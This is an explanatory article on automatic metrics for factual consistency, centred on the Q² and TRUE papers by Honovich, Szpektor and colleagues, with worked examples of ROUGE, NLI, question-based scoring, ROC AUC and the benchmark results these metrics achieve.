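# Q² and TRUE: Idan Szpektor and colleagues on evaluating factual consistency

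## What is factual consistency, and how can a metric for it be tested?

*Q²* and *TRUE* are research papers on automatically checking whether a machine-written text agrees with its source. In this field, a metric is an automatic method that takes a generated text and its source, called the grounding text, and returns a score. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a metric for dialogue systems that answer a user from a given passage. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) ran Q² and a range of rival metrics through the same test on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue responses, paraphrases and factual claims.

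Or Honovich is the first author of both papers and worked on them during an internship at Google Research. Idan Szpektor of Google Research is the fifth of six authors on Q², which appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2021, and the eighth of ten on TRUE, which appeared at NAACL in July 2022. Only Honovich, Szpektor and Roee Aharoni, also of Google Research, co-wrote both. The other authors came from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Google Research and Meta AI. According to his home page, Szpektor is a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research and leads work there on grounding, factuality and consistency.

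### A strict definition

TRUE defines a text as factually consistent when all the factual information in it agrees with the factual information in its grounding text, the only source that counts. The definition does not cover opinions, personal remarks or chit-chat, because no source could support or refute them. For example, Honovich and colleagues discuss a dialogue response that begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then explains that philately is the study of stamps; only the explanation needs support from the grounding text.

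Consistency in this sense is different from truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but a language model's summary and the BBC's own summary both added "2016". The year is correct, but under TRUE's definition it is inconsistent because nothing in the article supports it. If the article had misprinted the year as 2017, a summary that repeated the error would be consistent but false.

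Honovich and colleagues chose the strict rule in TRUE because judgments of what is true of the world depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. Whether one text agrees with another is a better-defined question, and two judges who read the same pair of texts have a fair chance of giving the same answer. The definition leaves open whether the source is right, so a faithful summary of a false article counts as consistent.

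Maynez and colleagues took the looser position that a summary may add information missing from the document if it is true. A good sports report, in their example, reflects an understanding of the game. They also noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Their data suggest that the disagreement made little practical difference, at least for the models of 2020. Trained annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of it was new information rather than garbled information from the article, and over 90% of the new information was wrong. A rule that rejects every unsupported addition would therefore seldom have rejected a true one. The rule would probably reject true additions more often as models learn more about the world, because in the same study the pretrained models, which were first trained on large amounts of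 other text, had the highest share of true additions.

Under the strict rule, some summaries written by people also count as inconsistent. In XSum, a widely used set of BBC articles, the summary is the opening sentence of each article and the source is the rest, so a summary often contains a first name that the source lacks. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found that annotators struggled to spot real errors when the opening sentence was missing from the article, so they put it back before asking for judgements.

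### Why counting shared words fails

For years the standard scores for generated text counted words. ROUGE, which researchers use for summaries, compares the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in a summary with those in a human-written reference. Precision is the share of the summary's n-grams that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary. ROUGE combines the two into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, relies on precision.

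Such counts give every word the same weight, however much it affects the meaning. In TRUE, Honovich and colleagues show a summary that gives the wrong age at death for Phyllis Schlafly, the American conservative activist. Every word except that number can still match. Wang and colleagues give a clearer example by adding "not" to the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". The new sentence has eight words, including all seven from the original. Precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7, and F1 is 0.93, even though the two sentences contradict each other. Counting pairs of words instead of single words lowers F1 only to 0.77.

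Comparing the summary with the source instead of a reference does not solve this problem. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article on the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898. The summary mistook her birth date for the date of her death, saying she "has died on March 5, 1898", yet every word of the summary appears in the article's first two sentences.

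Human judgements support these examples. Wang and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with people's judgements of consistency, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 100 a perfect one. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best word-counting score reached 30, and ROUGE with word pairs reached 18. On XSum, whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording, none passed 14. Durmus and colleagues found that overlap with the source correlated weakly with human judgements on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and not at all on XSum. Word counts do worst on the summaries that depart furthest from the source's wording. Durmus and colleagues' annotators also found the most inconsistent sentences in those summaries and agreed least with one another about them.

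### Entailment, and questions with answers

By 2021 researchers had two families of metric that tried to compare meanings. One grew out of work on textual entailment, Szpektor's own training. He took his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in 2009 under Ido Dagan, a co-author of an early shared task on the subject. In *Textual Entailment*, a talk from his doctoral years, Szpektor described entailment as a relation between two pieces of text, a "text" and a "hypothesis", that holds if a reader can infer from the text that the hypothesis is true.

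Natural language inference, or NLI, is the current form of the task. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it or neutral. With the London article as the premise, "Goldsmith will stand for mayor" is an entailment, "Goldsmith is Labour's candidate" is a contradiction, and "the election is in 2016" is neutral. To measure factual consistency, end-to-end NLI takes the whole grounding text as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. Contradicted and neutral texts both count as inconsistent. The fit is imperfect because an NLI model also requires support for opinions and small talk, which the definition of consistency leaves out.

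The early evidence on NLI was mixed. Durmus and colleagues found almost no correlation between an entailment model's scores and human judgements of summaries. In one case the source said that staff at a Welsh hospital were under "considerable pressure", the summary said that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate", and the model scored entailment at 73%. They attributed such errors to models having learned to rely on shared words, which is also ROUGE's weakness. In the same year, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment followed human judgements better than ROUGE did. The two teams used different models and different summaries, so the results do not strictly conflict, but together they did not justify using an existing NLI model with confidence.

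The other family works by question generation and question answering, QG-QA for short. Wang and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues each proposed a version for summaries in 2020. The idea is that a summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield, another player in the report. The method runs as follows:

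1. Pick out answer spans in the summary, meaning names and noun phrases such as "Kevin Sinfield".
2. Have a model write a question for each span: "Who scored their first try of the season?"
3. Have a second model answer the question from the source. Here it returns "Joel Moon".
4. Compare the two answers by the words they share, and average over all the questions.

Sinfield and Moon share no words, so this question scores 0. The swap would barely change a count of shared words over the whole summary, since Sinfield's name does occur in the article. The questions also have to be written from the summary to test whether the source supports what the summary states, because questions written from the source would test how much of the source the summary covers.

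Durmus and colleagues take the span from the summary as the correct answer, while Wang and colleagues have the model answer each of 20 questions twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Both metrics clearly outperformed those based on word counting. Wang and colleagues' metric reached a correlation of 55 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but only 17 on XSum. Durmus and colleagues' metric reached 32 and 26 on their own samples of the same two datasets. The questions also show a user where the inconsistency is, which a single entailment score cannot do. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) listed this as an advantage and the amount of computation they need as a drawback.

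However, comparing answers by shared words brought back the old problem on a smaller scale. When Wang and colleagues' model was asked where some mummified birds had been found, it answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers were right, but they shared no words, so the score was 0. In a check of 400 question-and-answer sets, 8% failed in this way, and for about a third the model gave a wrong answer from the article. Q² keeps the questions but uses an NLI model to compare the answers.

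It remained unclear whether QG-QA or NLI-based metrics were better. Wang and colleagues compared them directly on 373 source sentences, each paired with one consistent and one inconsistent summary sentence, and counted how often each metric preferred the consistent one. Their QG-QA metric did so 72% of the time, against 64% to 70% for three NLI-based models. Its lead over the best of these was about eight sentences.

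### Testing whole systems, or single texts

Testing a metric against human judgements is called meta-evaluation, and faults in the judgements carry over into the test. Wang and colleagues asked three people about each summary and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for XSum.

Until TRUE, most tests of this kind compared whole systems. The tester averages the metric's scores and the human scores for each of several summarisation systems, then checks whether the two sets of averages put the systems in the same order. One common measure of this is Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is the number of system pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so if the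 metric and the humans agree on 90 of them, τ is (90 − 30)/120, or 0.5. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) also describes a summary-level correlation, which compares the scores of different systems' summaries of one article and then averages over articles. This correlation is finer-grained, but it still measures only ordering, so it doesn't show whether the metric can tell if a given text is consistent.

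System-level correlations can make a metric look better than it is. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out that the usual test sets mix systems of very different quality, some about 5 ROUGE points apart, and almost any metric can rank those correctly. Researchers mostly use metrics to compare systems of similar quality, and the average gain reported in recent papers was half a point. When Deutsch and colleagues kept only the pairs of systems less than half a point apart, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human rankings. The system-level correlations are also imprecise. For one version of ROUGE, on 16 systems with 100 judged summaries each, the 95% confidence interval for τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

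Average scores can also hide a metric's mistakes on individual answers, which matter more to anyone who wants to catch a bad answer before a user reads it. Suppose one system makes one error in ten answers and another makes three. A metric that gives the first a higher average has ranked them correctly, even if it gave its low scores to answers that were right. Something similar happened in the Q² experiments. Honovich and colleagues simulated dialogue systems with between 5% and 25% inconsistent responses, and end-to-end NLI ranked them much as the human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.92. When the same NLI model classified individual responses as consistent or inconsistent, it was right 65.3% of the time, on a set where guessing would be right about half the time.

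TRUE therefore tests metrics at the level of individual examples. Each text has a human label, consistent or inconsistent, and each metric is scored by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Honovich and colleagues multiply it by 100, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

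A small case can be worked by hand. Say a metric gives three consistent texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent text. The texts at 0.9 and 0.7 beat both inconsistent ones, which is four pairs in the right order. The text at 0.4 beats 0.2 and loses to 0.6. Five pairs out of six are correct, and the AUC is 83. (A tie would count as half.)

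The name comes from another way to reach the same number. Set a threshold, accept every text that scores at least that much, and lower it step by step:

| Threshold | Consistent texts accepted | Inconsistent texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Plotting the share of consistent texts accepted against the share of inconsistent texts accepted gives a staircase. Its height is 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 1/3 + 1/2, which is again 5/6.

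Because the AUC covers every threshold, it allows a fair comparison between metrics that score on different scales. A user who wants to filter texts still has to pick one threshold, and the choice can affect accuracy a lot. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 sorts three of the five texts correctly and a threshold of 0.65 sorts four, but the AUC is 83 in both cases.

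## How does Q² check a dialogue response, and how well did it work?

Q² adapts the question-and-answer method from summaries to dialogue. Honovich and colleagues designed it for systems that chat with a user and receive a text to rely on at each turn. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset used in most of their experiments, this grounding text is a sentence from Wikipedia. In one exchange about asthma, the sentence mentioned "recurring symptoms" and "reversible airflow obstruction", and the system told the user that the symptoms were "recurring and reversible". The reply is fluent and reuses the right words, but "reversible" described the obstruction, not the symptoms.

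Unlike a summary, which only restates its source, a dialogue response also reacts to the user, offers opinions, asks questions and makes small talk, none of which needs support from the source. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Q² data. The grounding text compares American pancakes to Scotch pancakes, and the response begins "yes, i love american pancakes" before making the same comparison. The human label is "consistent", but an NLI model given the whole response finds no support for the statement about loving pancakes.

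Dialogue also has no single right reply, so a good response may differ greatly from the one a person gave. The human reply may not be a sound standard either. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) cites analyses of three dialogue datasets, including Wizard of Wikipedia, in which more than 60% of the human replies lacked support in the grounding text. Q² therefore ignores the human reply and compares the response with the grounding text.

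### From a response to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Mark the answer spans.** The language-processing library spaCy picks out all named entities and noun phrases in the response. In "John lives in Canada" these are "John" and "Canada".
2. **Generate questions.** T5-base, a language model fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia passages, takes the response and one span and produces candidate questions that the span should answer. Q² keeps the highest-ranked candidate that survives the next step.
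3. **Filter the questions.** A question-answering model first answers each question from the response itself. If it does not return the original span, Q² discards the question. Q² also discards questions whose subject is "I" or "you", or that contain "my" or "your". "What do I love?", generated from "I love cats", goes out under this rule.
4. **Answer from the grounding text.** The same question-answering model, ALBERT-Xlarge, now looks for the answer in the grounding text. Its training data included unanswerable questions, so it can also return "no answer".
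5. **Compare the two answers** and average the results over all the questions.

Experiments with *QAFactEval* (2021), a later metric for summaries, support Q²'s filtering and "no answer" option. The metric performed worse without filtering, and also when it scored the most probable answer to a question its model had judged unanswerable. A model forced to answer may pick a phrase that appears in both texts in different contexts, so the comparison counts a match despite the error.

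The main change from the earlier metrics is in the last step. Wang and colleagues compared answers by their shared words, so "US" and "United States" scored 0. When the two answers differ, Q² passes them to RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned here for NLI. The premise is the question followed by the answer from the grounding text, and the hypothesis is the same question followed by the answer from the response. For the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", the model has to decide whether "Los Angeles" entails "LA". Each question then gets a score:

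| Result of the comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| The answers match exactly | 1 |
| The answer from the grounding text entails the answer from the response | 1 |
| The two answers contradict each other | 0 |
| The grounding text gives no answer | 0 |
| The NLI model returns "neutral" | F1 over shared words |

In the neutral case, a three-word answer that contains both words of a two-word answer has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. Q² averages the scores for a response's questions to get the response's score, then averages the response scores to get the system's score.

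An exchange about giant pandas shows Q² working well. The grounding text was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the system replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". The important words in this false statement all appear in the source, so measuring word overlap would barely reveal the error. Q² selected "vulnerable species" from the reply and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer from the grounding text was "conservation", which did not match, so the question scored 0.

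The method can also wrongly flag a consistent response. In a conversation about the colour purple, the response was "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." This is consistent with the grounding text, which also places purple between blue and red. But one of the response's two valid questions was "What is purple?", and the answer taken from the response was "my favorite color", while the grounding text gave a different answer. The filter for personal statements checks only the question, so it missed the "my" in the answer. If that question scores 0, the response can score at most 0.5.

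When a response produces no valid question, Q² uses end-to-end NLI instead. Honovich and colleagues also compared Q² with end-to-end NLI in their experiments, but their paper gives the premise and hypothesis in opposite orders in two places. The notes to the published code (*orhonovich/q-squared*) make the response the premise and the grounding text the hypothesis. That order would test whether the response supports everything in the grounding text, so a correct response that used only half of the grounding text would fail. If the experiments used that order, they may have understated how well end-to-end NLI performs.

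### Results on Wizard of Wikipedia

Honovich and colleagues needed human-labelled responses, so three of them labelled the output of two dialogue systems. MemNet was the original system for Wizard of Wikipedia, and dodecaDialogue was a newer one trained on many dialogue tasks. The annotators sampled responses at random until they had 150 inconsistent ones from each system, then collected 150 consistent ones from each. They also labelled the other system's reply at the same point in each conversation, which brought the total to 1,088 responses in 544 conversations. Their agreement on a sample of 100 responses was 0.853 out of a possible 1, compared with at most 0.51 for Wang and colleagues' annotators on summaries.

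Many of the errors are small. One response said that French cuisine influenced Italian cuisine, when the grounding text said that Italian cuisine influenced French. Another called coffee "very acidic" when the source said "slightly".

Consistent responses had much higher average Q² scores than inconsistent ones, at 0.70 against 0.24 for dodecaDialogue and 0.76 against 0.14 for MemNet. Comparing answers by NLI instead of by shared words alone widened the gap by about 0.1 for dodecaDialogue and 0.08 for MemNet. When Szpektor and colleagues replaced the grounding text with a sentence from an unrelated dialogue, 99.6% of the questions had no answer, and the average score fell to 0.

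In the test on single responses, a response counted as consistent if it scored at least 0.5. The accuracy figures come from the 600 selected responses, half of which were consistent.

| Method | Accuracy on single responses | Average correlation when ranking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3% | 0.98 |
| Q² without the NLI comparison | 73.1% | 0.97 |
| End-to-end NLI | 65.3% | 0.92 |

Q² labelled about 72 more of the 600 responses correctly than end-to-end NLI did, but got more than one in five wrong. The NLI comparison accounts for about 25 of Q²'s correct labels.

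The methods look much closer when compared by correlation. The figures in the last column come from the five simulated systems mentioned earlier, each of which the researchers drew at random 1,000 times. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and for five systems equals 1 − Σd²/20, where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. If a metric swaps two neighbouring systems, two of the differences are 1 and the correlation is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. An average of 0.92 therefore means less than one such swap per ranking, and 0.98 means about one swap in every five rankings. Even a plain count of the words that the response shares with the grounding text averaged 0.88. Each simulated system's score was an average over 350 responses, so most of the errors on single responses cancelled out.

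Honovich and colleagues also concluded that Q² is robust to the quality of its parts, a claim that calls for the same caution. They replaced the question generator, and then the question-answering model, with a smaller version, and the correlation stayed above 0.97 both times. But with the smaller question generator, the gap between the average scores of dodecaDialogue's consistent and inconsistent responses shrank modestly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

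### Two other datasets

Topical-Chat contains conversations that draw on Wikipedia, newspaper articles and Reddit. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how well each response used its grounding text. These ratings measure consistency only loosely, because a response also loses marks for using too little of the text. On 260 responses, Q² had a Spearman correlation of 0.458 with the ratings, against 0.447 for USR, an earlier metric for dialogue. Honovich and colleagues reported a significant improvement, but the sampling error on a correlation of this size is about 0.05, so a lead of 0.011 means little. Q² had a larger lead in Pearson correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, with 0.470 against 0.318. Without the NLI comparison, Q²'s Spearman correlation fell to 0.393.

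Dialogue NLI tests whether a line of dialogue fits a description of the speaker or something the speaker said earlier. The test is about personal statements, so the researchers switched off the filter for "I" and "my". Q² was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for its own NLI model applied end to end. For this test, they chose the threshold on a separate part of the data, and the best value was 0.1. They had not tuned the 0.5 threshold they used on Wizard of Wikipedia, so the 77.3% accuracy there may not be the best Q² could reach. The best threshold evidently differs between datasets, so anyone who wants to filter responses with Q² needs some labelled examples to set it.

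### Ordinary conversation is harder

The 600 test responses were easier to evaluate than ordinary dialogue. The annotators skipped consistent responses that were only chit-chat and inconsistent ones that were unclear or incoherent. Between 6% and 8% of the selected responses had no valid question, compared with about 20% in a random sample. Q² therefore scores roughly one in five ordinary responses with end-to-end NLI, the weaker method in these tests.

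Pronouns can also make questions fail. If a response begins "he won an album of his own in 2015", only the earlier conversation shows who "he" is. Honovich and colleagues tried replacing pronouns with the names they stood for. The share of dodecaDialogue's responses with at least one valid question rose to 98%, but the replacement software made mistakes, and scores fell slightly for both consistent and inconsistent responses. The researchers left the problem for later work.

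Dziri and colleagues tested Q² on a much larger and less selective set of about 12,000 responses, from four systems that they had trained on each of three datasets. Their annotators used a separate label for generic replies such as "I don't know about that", which are harmless and often better than an invention. Q² gave higher scores to supported responses than to the rest, but its scores did not separate generic replies from unsupported ones. It was the only metric tested that still clearly separated supported responses from unsupported ones when they paraphrased the source instead of copying it. The other metrics measured word overlap or similarity in meaning.

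The length of the grounding text mattered more. It averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia. In the other two datasets, one of which was Topical-Chat, the averages were 215 and 271 words, and supported and unsupported responses received nearly the same scores. The main Q² experiments used single sentences as grounding text, so their results may not carry over to a system that answers from whole documents.

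Q² is also slow. Honovich and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to score 150 responses on four CPUs, or 36 to 48 seconds per response. By Steen and colleagues' count, the question generator runs once for every word or word fragment it produces, and each question then requires one call to the question-answering model and one to the NLI model. Four eight-word questions therefore take about 40 calls, compared with one for end-to-end NLI.

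They also showed that an NLI model that needs little compute can learn to ignore chit-chat. Their unmodified model gave lower scores to responses containing the word "I", although the human labels in the Q² data had almost no relation to that word. So they added stock personal phrases to the model's training examples and left the labels unchanged. They also subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, which separates a harmless "neutral" remark from a real conflict, and averaged 15 slightly varied runs of the model. These changes raised its ROC AUC on the Q² responses from 79.8 to 89.4, compared with 80.9 for Q² itself. The subtraction helped most, adding 6.5 points on its own, and the extra phrases added 4.2. Much of Q²'s early lead over end-to-end NLI therefore seems to have come from comparing it with an NLI model that nobody had adapted to dialogue.

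### How far the questions explain a score

Q² returns its questions and both sets of answers along with the score, so a reader can see why a response scored badly. Comparing "vulnerable species" with "conservation" is enough to explain the panda example. A reader can just as easily see that the purple example is a false alarm.

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested how well two metrics similar to Q² locate errors in summaries. It checked whether the metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval, flagged the same phrases as human annotators. Both did worse than a trivial method that flags any content word missing from the article. The main cause was that a question written from a faulty summary often repeats the fault. On one set of inconsistent XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained unsupported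 material from the summary. Such a question has no answer in the article, so the metric flags a correct phrase as an error. Questions written by people did not solve the problem.

Kamoi and colleagues did not test Q², but it generates questions in the same way as the methods they tested. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024), Cattan, Roit and colleagues, including Szpektor and Aharoni, ran Q² on a summary about a man who "died of measles". The source article confirmed that he had measles and had died, but the cause of death was still unknown. One Q² question was "Who died of measles?", with the answer "a man". Q² marked that answer as unsupported, although the man's death was not in doubt. Four of the five questions failed, and the list of failed questions did not show which facts were wrong.

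Cattan and colleagues proposed smaller questions that each test one relation, such as "Who died?" and "How did someone die?" Only the second fails here. People compared 37 pairs of summaries for consistency. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.73 with scores from the smaller questions, whose answers human annotators had judged, and 0.2 with scores from the older kind. On 16 pairs of biographies the older kind did slightly better, 0.81 against 0.71, but the sample was too small to show which was better. The Q² trail is easiest to trust when a response makes one claim, as the panda response did. When a sentence makes several claims, a reader has to check whether the answer or the question is at fault.

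## Which metrics did TRUE find strongest, and how far can its ranking be trusted?

The 11 datasets that Honovich and colleagues gathered for TRUE hold about 105,000 texts, all with human labels from earlier work.

| Task | Datasets | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | FRANK, SummEval, MNBM, QAGS-CNNDM, QAGS-XSum | 5,245 |
| Dialogue | BEGIN, Q², DialFact | 10,613 |
| Fact verification | FEVER, VitaminC | 81,263 |
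| Paraphrasing | PAWS | 8,000 |

MNBM contains the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues checked, and the two QAGS sets contain Wang and colleagues' summaries. BEGIN is an early version of the dialogue data from Dziri and colleagues. In FEVER and VitaminC, each text is a short claim, and the grounding text is evidence from Wikipedia.

### From many labels to two

The original labels ranged from five-point ratings to lists of error types, and Honovich and colleagues converted all of them to "consistent" or "inconsistent". In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers had rated the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5. TRUE drops the crowd workers' ratings and counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. BEGIN's annotators had sorted responses into five classes: entailed by the source, contradicted by it, hallucinated, off-topic and generic. Only the entailed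 responses count as consistent in TRUE.

Of TRUE's datasets, PAWS was the least suited to measuring consistency, because its annotators judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. A sentence that repeats only half of its source is consistent with it but doesn't paraphrase it. TRUE included PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the second swaps their roles.

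Using only two labels makes the datasets comparable but discards the severity and type of each error. A SummEval summary with ratings of 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one with three 1s. In BEGIN, harmless generic replies, which Dziri and colleagues later labeled separately, get the same label as invented facts. This also fits poorly with TRUE's own definition of consistency, since a reply without factual content can't contradict the source. Honovich and colleagues defended the two-label scheme by arguing that most existing datasets did not record error types and that anyone filtering out bad texts has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway.

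### The three leading metrics

Three of the 12 metrics in the study scored well above the rest. One was plain end-to-end NLI with a very large language model, T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it for 25,000 steps on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. The fine-tuned model accepts up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

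SummaC also uses NLI, but one sentence at a time. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that NLI models fail on long documents because they learn from single sentences. Their method pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and computes the probability of entailment for each pair. In their example, a source of four sentences and a summary of three give twelve probabilities:

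| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages these numbers to get 0.67. Nothing in the source supports the third summary sentence, as the numbers in its column show. When an NLI model processed the same source and summary as whole texts, it gave a 0.91 probability that the source entailed the summary.

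But splitting seems to matter less when the NLI model is better trained. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on consistent texts and on inconsistent ones. With an NLI model trained on one standard dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, the simple version scored 72.1% with or without splitting. This may be why T5-11B did so well in TRUE without splitting.

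The third of the leading metrics was a new version of Q². Honovich and colleagues rebuilt the 2021 original, using T5-11B to write the questions, answer them and compare the answers. They also loosened the question filter, which had required the answer taken from the generated text to match the original span exactly. The new version keeps a question if the two share enough words.

### A near tie at the top

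The main comparison uses each dataset's development set, which researchers normally use for tuning, and averages the ROC AUC over nine datasets. It leaves out VitaminC and FEVER because SummaC's NLI model had been trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. SummaC scored 97.9 on VitaminC, far above its usual level.

| Metric | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the three leaders' scores | 86.0 |
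| NLI with T5-11B | 81.5 |
| SummaC | 81.4 |
| Q² | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 |
| BERTScore, BLEURT and QuestEval | 71.4 each |
| FactCC | 66.7 |
| Shared words (F1) | 63.8 |

BARTScore, the best of the rest, uses the probability that a language model assigns to the generated text given the source. It trails Q² by 8.5 points, while less than one point separates the three leaders. Their order also changes from dataset to dataset:

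| Dataset | NLI with T5-11B | SummaC | Q² | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-XSum | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 49.5 |
| MNBM | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 64.2 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 77.5 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 87.9 |

BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, scores highest on BEGIN, and even counting shared words reaches 86.4. Both do well because BEGIN's consistent responses share many more words with the source than its inconsistent ones do, with an average overlap of 0.55 compared with 0.21. No other dataset has a gap nearly as wide. In PAWS the two averages are 0.938 and 0.934, and counting shared words does no better than chance.

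On the separate test sets, the top three metrics were SummaC at 86.2, Q² at 85.2 and NLI at 83.8. Only four of the nine datasets had a test set, and they did not include MNBM or QAGS-XSum, where NLI had its largest leads. NLI also comes last of the three on the development sets of those four datasets, about two points behind the others, so the choice of datasets accounts for most of the change in order. The ranking also depends somewhat on the measure used. When Honovich and colleagues tuned a threshold for each dataset and counted correct decisions, Q² led the development sets with 75.7% and the other two were within a point of it, so all three got about one decision in four wrong.

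The average of the three top metrics' scores beat the best single metric by 4.5 points. Q² and SummaC together reached 84.9 and the two NLI methods together reached 83.8, so question-based and entailment-based metrics seem to catch partly different errors. In most of the cases that the average corrected, only one of the three metrics had been wrong. Combining metrics takes more computation, however. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues measured about 430 documents a minute for SummaC and 20 to 40 for methods that generate questions.

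Metrics with similar average scores can still disagree about many individual texts. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) showed this with newer metrics. GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller specialised model had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, yet on 5 of 14 datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported. On one dataset their balanced accuracy was the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was better at accepting supported claims and the other model was better at rejecting unsupported ones.

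### Size, length and age

Model size explains part of the lead. NLI with T5-Large, a much smaller relative of T5-11B, averaged 76.8, compared with 81.5 for T5-11B. That is still 4.6 points above BARTScore, so about half of T5-11B's advantage came from its size. SummaC did almost as well as T5-11B with a far smaller NLI model, which makes it the most efficient of the three.

All three leading metrics did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, although NLI and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources longer than 500. Length may not be the only cause, because nearly all the long sources in the comparison belong to summaries, which may be harder to judge. The grounding texts for dialogue and paraphrasing are all shorter than 200 tokens, and the average in FEVER is 59.

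Splitting the source can also cause errors when a claim combines facts from distant passages. When Godbole and Jia split the sources for one metric into pieces of about 500 tokens, the metric accepted 6% fewer claims on average. Rejections increased most where no single piece contained all the wording that the claim shared with the source. SummaC checks one source sentence at a time, so it should be more prone to these errors.

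TRUE's averages also combine summaries from older and newer systems. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) grouped summaries by the age of the system in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, SummaC's simple version had a balanced accuracy of 76.3% on summaries from the oldest systems, which make obvious errors such as repetition, and 63.3% on summaries from the newest systems in the study. The metrics showed no such steady decline on XSum. A high average on old summaries is therefore weak evidence that a metric will catch the subtler errors of a later system.

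### One false detail among true ones

The François Fillon example in TRUE shows how Q² can miss a subtle error. French police had interviewed Fillon, then a presidential candidate, and his wife Penelope over claims that she "was paid for fake work". The summary got the names, the police and the questioning right, but said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Q² gave it a high average score because most of the questions had the same answer in both texts. If nine of ten answers match, for example, the score is 0.9 even when the central claim is false.

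SummaC averages over sentences and has the same weakness, so padding a summary can raise its score. Adding three sentences copied from the source, each scoring close to 1, would lift the 0.67 in the worked example to about 0.84 without correcting any errors. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended random source sentences to real summaries with known errors. Scores from most metrics, including the trained version of SummaC, often rose at least as much as they did after a real correction.

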